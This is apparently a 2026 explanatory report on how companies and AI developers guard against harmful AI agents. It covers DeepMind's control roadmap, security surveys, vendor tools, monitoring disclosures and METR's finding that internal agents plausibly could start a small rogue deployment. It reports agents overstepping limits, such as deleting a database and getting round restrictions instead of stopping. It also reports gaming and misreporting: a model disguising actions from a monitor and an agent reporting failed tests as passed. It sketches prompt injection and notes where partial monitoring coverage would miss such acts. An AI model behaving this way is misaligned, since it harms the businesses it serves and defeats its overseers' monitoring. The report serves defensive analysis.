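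In another survey, published after DeepMind's plan, the research firm Enterprise Management Associates questioned 202 IT and security leaders for the security company Cequence. They worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were using or evaluating agents (Lagonsin, *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence*, 2026). According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026), 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than necessary, but only 33% enforced that limit.

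At least 61% of respondents must therefore have been confident without enforcing the limit. Some may have been right, since an agent can have suitable access by luck or because it does very little. But leaders who believe the problem is solved have little reason to follow Flynn's advice.

Comparing this survey with January's would not show whether the plan changed anything, because the respondents were different and the two 33% figures come from different questions. The August figure is the share who enforced limits, and the January figure is the share who changed access in real time.

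Many companies were already matching safeguards to risk before June. In another January survey, which the vendor Token Security paid for, the Cloud Security Alliance polled 418 professionals and found that 53% of organisations let agents act alone on low-risk tasks but had people review riskier ones. Only 13% reported fully autonomous operation. This practice is close to DeepMind's principle that safeguards should depend on the possible harm. However, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*, most enterprises had agents running that they hadn't known about, and companies can't send an unknown agent's riskier actions for review.

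### Logs, off switches and money

Commentators drew other lessons for companies, and often presented their own advice alongside DeepMind's. The table separates the two.

| Lesson | What comes from DeepMind | What commentators added |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access | Permissions should follow verified behaviour (Shah and Flynn) and change with the task (Flynn) | Give each agent its own account, with access that expires (Kulpa) |
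| Keep logs | Activity logs are among the roadmap's safeguards, according to Kahn | Keep an audit record of every action (*From I Ask You Answer to I Say You Do*) |
| Be able to stop an agent | Supervisors can block an action, and the roadmap's diagram includes a shutdown capability | Set up an emergency switch for irreversible operations (*From I Ask You Answer to I Say You Do*) |
| Budget for defence | The cost of defence rises with a model's capability, according to The Stack's account of the roadmap | Slower adoption may be worth it if greater trust wins contracts (TheStreet) |
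| Ask a person first | The prototype sends suspicious findings to people for review | Require human approval before sensitive actions (*Google Is Prepping For Rogue AI*) |

The last row shows that the two can easily be confused. The prototype's reviews happen after the event. Approval in advance protects much better against an irreversible mistake, but it slows every task that needs it.

Companies seem less prepared to stop an agent than to act on the plan's other lessons. ISACA is a professional body for people who audit, secure and govern computer systems. Its *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 56% of respondents didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident. 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI. Only 12% had such a process and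 tested it regularly, according to an ISACA blog post.

Some of those who didn't know may work in organisations where other staff run a good process, but that is only slightly reassuring in an emergency. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) also reports that 32% believed they could halt a system within an hour. The PocketOS agent deleted the database in nine seconds, so a switch that a person has to find and press would have been useless there. It would help more against an agent that does harm gradually, for example by sending customers wrong invoices all afternoon.

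ISACA's poll has the largest sample among these security surveys. No vendor selling agent controls commissioned it, although ISACA sells training and credentials in AI security. The poll came out in May, before the plan, and covered AI systems in general.

Cost got little attention outside the trade press. The Stack opened by warning that restraining a company's agents will cost "a lot more" once they reach the roadmap's second risk level. Running costs were already a problem for many companies. PPC Land's *KPMG finds 49% cut AI agent rollouts when costs outran value* (2026) covers a survey of 2,145 senior leaders that the consultancy KPMG published on 24 June, six days after the plan. Nearly half had narrowed, delayed or paused their use of agents after running costs began to exceed the value produced, and only 7% said their organisation had reached an established return on its investment.

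KPMG's finding shows that some companies have little room for added costs, but it covers running costs of all kinds, so it doesn't show that security was to blame. If an agent saves $100,000 a year and costs $85,000 to run, another $20,000 for monitoring turns a $15,000 gain into a $5,000 loss. The company might then drop the agent, or keep it and drop the monitoring.

DeepMind's plan partly eases the burden on companies because it requires fewer defences for weaker agents and reversible tasks. A company whose agent sorts invoices into folders can review the logs later and move any misfiled invoices. It has no reason to pay for the defences Google might need around an agent capable of a major cyberattack.

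### A plan that nobody has to follow

The articles by Rowe and The Stack presented the roadmap as if it covered other businesses, so companies could have mistaken it for a compliance standard, which sets requirements that somebody usually checks. The roadmap imposes requirements and checks only on Google, which adopted it voluntarily. DeepMind offers the early draft to everyone else as a possible model.

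Most companies would also find the plan hard to follow. Google can test how well its own models might escape detection and how much harm they could do, but a company that rents an agent would mostly have to rely on what the supplier tells it. The company may not see the model's full written reasoning, and it is even less likely to have access to the model's internal activity.

A voluntary document can still become something companies are expected to follow. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue became the usual way to describe attacks without any law requiring it, and Shah and Flynn call it "industry-standard". TheStreet argued in the Miami Herald that companies able to show their agents are secure may have an advantage in winning long-term contracts. If large customers began asking suppliers whether they followed DeepMind's levels, suppliers would have a strong reason to say yes. For now, a company looking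 for official advice would do better to start with the guidance that CISA and its partner agencies published in May. It isn't binding either, but the agencies wrote it for organisations in general.

### "Insider threat" as a sales phrase

DeepMind helped spread the idea of agents as insider threats, but others had used it first. In January, Wendi Whitmore, a senior security executive at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, told the technology site The Register that agents were a significant insider threat for 2026. Today's General Counsel's *AI Agents Are an Emerging Insider Risk Companies Can’t Ignore* (2026) relayed her warning to company lawyers on 16 January, five months before DeepMind's plan. SC Media's *AI agents shape up to be leading insider threat this year* reported her concern about a "superuser problem", in which agents gain wide access without proper oversight.

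After DeepMind adopted the phrase "insider threat", other companies could cite Google when they used it. In June the training company AI CERTs published *Insider Threat AI*, which promises to analyze DeepMind's roadmap and explain how "certification paths" can prepare security leaders, though Shah and Flynn's post doesn't mention certificates.

By autumn the phrase "insider threat" was appearing in commercial content for a general audience. On 3 November, TIME's website published *AI Agents Are the New Insider Threat Most Companies Aren't Watching* (2026) under the label "Branded Contributor Content". Similar headlines had been appearing for ten months. The phrase is the article's only connection to DeepMind's plan, and it was common enough by then that a marketer could have picked it up anywhere.

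The phrase "insider threat" also covers two different dangers. Whitmore was mainly describing agents with too much access and too little oversight, whereas DeepMind planned for an agent that may be working against its owner. Software that removes unnecessary permissions can do a lot about excessive access, but it won't catch the work sabotage Shah described. A company shopping for protection against "insider threats" therefore needs to ask the seller which danger the product addresses.

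## How other developers' agent security measures compare

Rowe wrote in Tech.co that OpenAI was releasing security features for its own AI tools, and took this and DeepMind's plan as a sign that top AI companies were "taking security risks more seriously than ever". OpenAI's releases are tools for finding and repairing flaws in software, so they don't much help a business choosing between Gemini and ChatGPT to judge which developer guards its agents better.

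### What OpenAI released in June

OpenAI made its announcement on 22 June, four days after DeepMind's and on the same day as Rowe's article. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) covers several projects, two of which Rowe mentions.

GPT-5.5-Cyber is a version of GPT-5.5 for security specialists. Ordinary models refuse some requests that could help an attacker, such as writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable, even though defenders also need such code. GPT-5.5-Cyber refuses less often, so OpenAI offers it only to defenders it has vetted. OpenAI (2026) says that the model's safeguards still block malicious activity such as stealing passwords, and that from 1 June individuals using the most permissive models had to add stronger account protection.

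OpenAI reports that the new version reproduced 85.6% of known flaws on one test, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5. The gap was much wider on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, the skill closest to actual hacking, where the new version scored 39.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 25.95%. Under DeepMind's plan, such an improvement would call for stricter prevention, but OpenAI's announcement is mainly about who may use the model. The break-in at Hugging Face a month later, which began in OpenAI's own test, showed that vetting users does not control what agents do.

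Codex Security, which works with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, looks for flaws in a program, checks whether an attacker could reach them and drafts repairs. People decide which repairs to apply. Rowe wrote that OpenAI had "just released" it as a plugin, but the plugin was already available on 3 June, when Vaughan's *Codex Security Plugin* (2026) described how to use it. OpenAI's *Codex Security plugin changelog* (2026) lists version 0.1.9 for June, and the 22 June announcement calls the release an update. An online version dates from March. GPT-5.5-Cyber wasn't new either. OpenAI had announced a limited preview on 7 May in *GPT‑5.5とGPT‑5.5‑CyberでTrusted Access for Cyberを拡大* (2026), the Japanese version of its announcement. Given these dates, neither product can have been a response to DeepMind's plan.

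The online version had scanned more than 30,000 codebases by June. Human reviewers had marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and an automatic check had judged over 500,000 to be fixed. OpenAI argues that repairing flaws is now harder than finding them. Maintainers of free software already receive thousands of reports, many of them wrong, so OpenAI is also paying security researchers to check findings for more than 30 such projects before the maintainers receive them.

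### Three problems called "agent security"

Consider an agent that maintains the payment software of an online shop. Its owner could have three quite different security problems in mind:

- **The agent itself may cause harm.** It might delete customer records because it takes them for clutter, or report that a failed test passed.
- **An attacker may turn the agent by prompt injection.** A customer complaint might contain hidden text telling the agent to send the shop's customer list to a stranger. An agent with no bad aims of its own could obey, because it has mistaken part of its reading material for an order.
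- **AI may help defend other software.** The agent might search the payment program for a flaw that a thief could use. Here the danger comes from the thief, and the agent is part of the defence.

A fix for one problem may not help with another. Repairing the payment program won't stop the agent from deleting records, and teaching the agent to ignore orders in customer complaints won't help if it hides failed tests without being told to. Access limits are more widely useful, because an agent that can't open the customer list can't leak it, no matter who wants it.

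DeepMind's roadmap is mostly about harm by the agent itself. Shah and Flynn mention resistance to prompt injection once, in a list of "traditional safeguards" that the roadmap builds on. A supervisor model could still catch a hijacked agent, since it reviews the agent's actions regardless of who ordered them. A year earlier, *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz and Olive, 2025) covered agent security more broadly. It calls for agents with clearly identified human controllers, limited powers and actions that people can observe. All three principles would help against a hijacked agent as well as a misaligned one, though Díaz and Olive call their framework "aspirational".

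GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex Security are meant to defend other software, so Rowe was comparing a plan for restraining agents with products that use AI for security engineering. He was right that both companies were investing in security, but they were investing in different kinds. DeepMind's policy paper would have been a closer match for OpenAI's announcement, because one of the paper's three layers is about strengthening the people who defend computer networks.

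Coding agents write a growing amount of software, and a scanner such as Codex Security may find flaws that they introduce, whether by accident or on purpose. It could therefore act as a modest check on sabotage, but it wouldn't detect an agent that copied a secret file or misreported an experiment.

### Four frameworks in four days?

*Google DeepMind's AI Control Roadmap* (2026), from the technology site Tech Jacks Solutions, counts DeepMind's plan as the fourth agent security framework in four days, after releases by Databricks on 15 June, Beyond Identity on 16 June and Hugging Face on 17 June. The site says the four overlap and that their convergence "isn't coincidental".

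The site is a poor guide to DeepMind's measures. It says in its verification note that it couldn't extract readable text from DeepMind's two PDFs, yet it lists delegation protocols, reputation systems and "virtual agent economies" among the roadmap's 15 defences. Those sound like measures for large groups of agents with different owners, which is the policy paper's subject, and they don't resemble the logs, access controls and monitoring that Kahn described in Fortune. The site also had little basis for its claim that no existing toolkit for building agents covers everything in the roadmap.

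The other three companies' own pages only partly support the story. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, did release a relevant tool. In *Introducing Omnigent*, Zaharia, Uhlenhuth and Zumar describe a free program that lets engineers combine several agents, control them and share their work with colleagues. The controls can depend on what an agent has already done. For example, a company could require a person's approval before an agent publishes code if the agent has just downloaded unfamiliar software, or pause an agent each time it spends $100. This is close to Flynn's argument that permissions should change with the task. But security is one of Omnigent's three purposes, and Databricks describes the program as an early test version.

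Beyond Identity sells software that controls which employees can log in to which programs. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond Identity launches Ceros AI agent security platform* (2026) reported on 16 June that the company's Ceros product extends those controls to agents and can help a company trace a suspicious file change to the agent responsible. Beyond Identity was already teaching customers to use Ceros on *The Beyond Blog* on 24 February, months before the reported launch. Another post that month is about a prompt injection attack in which Claude sent files out using the attacker's key.

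Beyond Identity's *Introducing Ceros* contrasts Ceros with monitoring tools that only "watch and report", and says that stolen passwords and keys become useless without the original device. That may be a strong defence against thieves, but an approved agent on an approved device could still do damage with the access it has, and DeepMind planned for that case.

Hugging Face's *Agentic Resource Discovery* (2026) introduces a draft standard that helps agents find tools and other agents, not a security framework. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* states that the standard "doesn't replace authentication, authorization, governance, or organizational trust decisions". It also wasn't a competitor's alternative to the roadmap, because Google helped develop it, and Google's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* presents it as a joint effort.

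The standard could even add to a security department's work. An agent that once had a dozen tools chosen by its owner might now find thousands, and a tool from a stranger could carry hidden instructions. But Google lists tool safety checks among the problems the standard should solve, and Microsoft notes that a company can run its own search service limited to tools it has approved.

### What the laboratories had published about their own agents

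Anthropic wrote about monitoring its internal agents in its February 2026 Risk Report, four months before DeepMind published the roadmap. The report lists automatic monitoring of staff use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, as well as security monitoring and checks on proposed code changes. It also includes informal monitoring, meaning that employees may notice odd behaviour as they work. The automatic monitoring of Claude Code happens after the agent has acted, as in DeepMind's prototype.

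Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the Claude Mythos Preview model on 7 April. Three days later it corrected its account of how it had tested its monitoring, clarifying that testers had tried to defeat one key component, not the full system. The difference is large because a good monitor is of little use if its warnings never reach anyone. In their post, Shah and Flynn mention drills to test Google's defences but, unlike Anthropic, don't describe what any drill covered.

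*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary, discusses the company's next assessment, in which Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It did so mainly because of unsanctioned attacks on real systems, although it thought its formal arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Anthropic also disclosed that its monitors review some kinds of internal AI traffic in full and only a sample of others.

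DeepMind also tracks this measure, which it calls "coverage", but its post gives no figure. Reviewing a sample is enough to find common problems. A company that reviews one task in ten will soon discover if its agents often delete the wrong files, but it would probably miss a single theft. Partial coverage therefore offers the least reassurance about the rarest and most serious acts.

In an outside review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. But METR found several of the supporting claims weak, and would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A developer that uses a new model internally before releasing it has no such record, and the agents that DeepMind's roadmap covers could include such unreleased models.

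METR can also see evidence that the public can't. Anthropic gave METR an unpublished document, which included an internal review and some monitoring results, for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Readers have to trust METR's judgment of that material.

Daybreak is a misleading basis for judging OpenAI's internal security, because OpenAI has published separately on the coding agents its own staff use. The company evidently had some monitoring by the summer, since one incident it disclosed involved a model disguising its actions from a monitor. It is mildly encouraging that OpenAI noticed the disguise, but the incident doesn't show how often such disguises worked.

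The best comparison across companies is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

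METR concluded that, between mid-February and mid-March, such agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. They lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to shut it down, though METR expected this to change substantially within months. DeepMind's catalogue of threats lists much the same danger under loss of control. Google took part in the review, so DeepMind presumably knew of the finding when it published a plan for a "hypothetical" adversary. The finding doesn't contradict that word, because METR judged what agents could plausibly do and didn't report catching any company's agents running such a deployment. But it does make Rowe's word "mundane" harder to defend.

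METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls its assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development the most rigorous independent one so far. It may be, but the terms favoured the companies. Any of them could have withdrawn without METR telling the public, and they could remove private information from the report. METR also acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A reader commented under the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". The report is useful evidence that the danger was plausible across the industry, but it offers almost none on whether Google guarded its agents better than OpenAI did.

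Microsoft wasn't one of the four. Its main general account of its safety work from this period is the *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, dated 1 September 2026. In it, the company says it has set up an alliance with 18 universities on six continents to look for weaknesses in AI. The alliance gives outsiders a part in testing for AI risks in general, but not specifically for risks from agents working inside Microsoft.

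### Microsoft's code of conduct and Nadella's insiders

On 14 September Microsoft published a draft "Humanist AI Code of Conduct". Microsoft wants the 37-page document to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). It applies to the company's in-house AI (Reuters via BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026). Models must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

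An agent that followed that last rule would have avoided most of the incidents in Anthropic's October report, where Claude usually got round a restriction instead of stopping. But the code is a document about alignment, because it describes how a model should behave. DeepMind's roadmap is more of a plan for an agent that ignores such rules, so a developer could sensibly want both.

On 10 October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, took a position much closer to DeepMind's. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) argues that companies should treat advanced models as insider risks, "not because they are necessarily malicious" but because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. He uses "Super Intelligence" to mean today's most advanced AI, so the essay is about systems that companies already use. His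 definition of the risk covers mistakes and prompt injection as well as disloyalty, which makes it broader than DeepMind's threat model and probably a better description of what most companies face.

Nadella's approach also relies less on supervisor models than DeepMind's plan does. He accepts that companies should use models to test other models, but warns that they can end up with one opaque model watching another, or "nested black boxes". He wants fixed controls outside the model to limit what it can access and do. For instance, a rule that any payment over $10,000 needs a manager's signature applies even if the agent is trying to get around it and the supervisor model misses the attempt.

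Fixed controls are a good answer to Dawn Song's worry about supervisors that protect their peers, but they won't catch a misleading report. Somebody has to read the reports, and if agents produce thousands a day, another AI system will probably have to help.

Nadella also wants access to the reasoning that models write out as they work. He calls this access "non-negotiable" but concedes that nobody yet knows how to make the reasoning consistently faithful. DeepMind's plan also allows for this limit.

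The practical part of Nadella's proposal is a set of seven rules, which Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, sums up as "trust the model the least". One rule is that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. This advice was timely, because most respondents to ISACA's May survey didn't know how long that would take at their organisation. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026), a Bloomberg story, emphasises his point that companies shouldn't simply rely on AI developers' assurances. That advice suits Microsoft, which sells access-management software and offers its customers other developers' models, but it also applies to Microsoft's own models.

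Neither document appears to credit DeepMind explicitly. Nadella introduces the insider comparison without mentioning the roadmap, and credits decades of corporate practice and a security principle from the 1970s. Reuters connects the draft code to "growing industry concern" about keeping future AI under human control. Security companies were already calling agents insider threats in January, so the missing credit is not evidence of borrowing. DeepMind may have made the comparison more respectable, but Nadella could easily have arrived at it without reading the roadmap.

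The table covers the main measures. "Harm by the agent" means harm that doesn't depend on an outside attacker.

| Developer and measure | Date (2026) | Problem addressed | Whose agents are covered | Can outsiders check the claims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, internal monitoring | February, with updates in April and August | Harm by the agent | Anthropic's own | Partly. METR reviewed some claims and saw unpublished evidence |
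| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, review by METR | Assessed February to March, published May | Harm by the agent | The four companies' own | METR could, on terms that let companies withdraw or redact |
| Databricks, Omnigent | June | Harm by the agent, and some protection against hijacking | Its users' | Yes, the code is public |
| Beyond Identity, Ceros | In use by February, press launch 16 June | Unauthorised access, including by hijacked agents | Its customers' | Customers can try it |
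| Hugging Face, Microsoft, Google and others, discovery standard | 17 June | None of the three directly; it helps agents find tools | Any that adopt it | Yes, the draft is public |
| Google DeepMind, the roadmap | 18 June | Harm by the agent | Google's own | The plan is public, but the post gives no figures for coverage or missed actions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex Security | Updates on 22 June | Defence of other software | None; the tools examine users' code | Users can test the scanner; only vetted defenders can use the model |
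| Microsoft, draft code of conduct | 14 September | Harm by the agent | Microsoft's in-house models, from 2027 | The text is public, but there are no results yet |
| Microsoft, Nadella's seven rules | October | Harm by the agent, and hijacking | Any company's | They are advice, so there is no performance to check |
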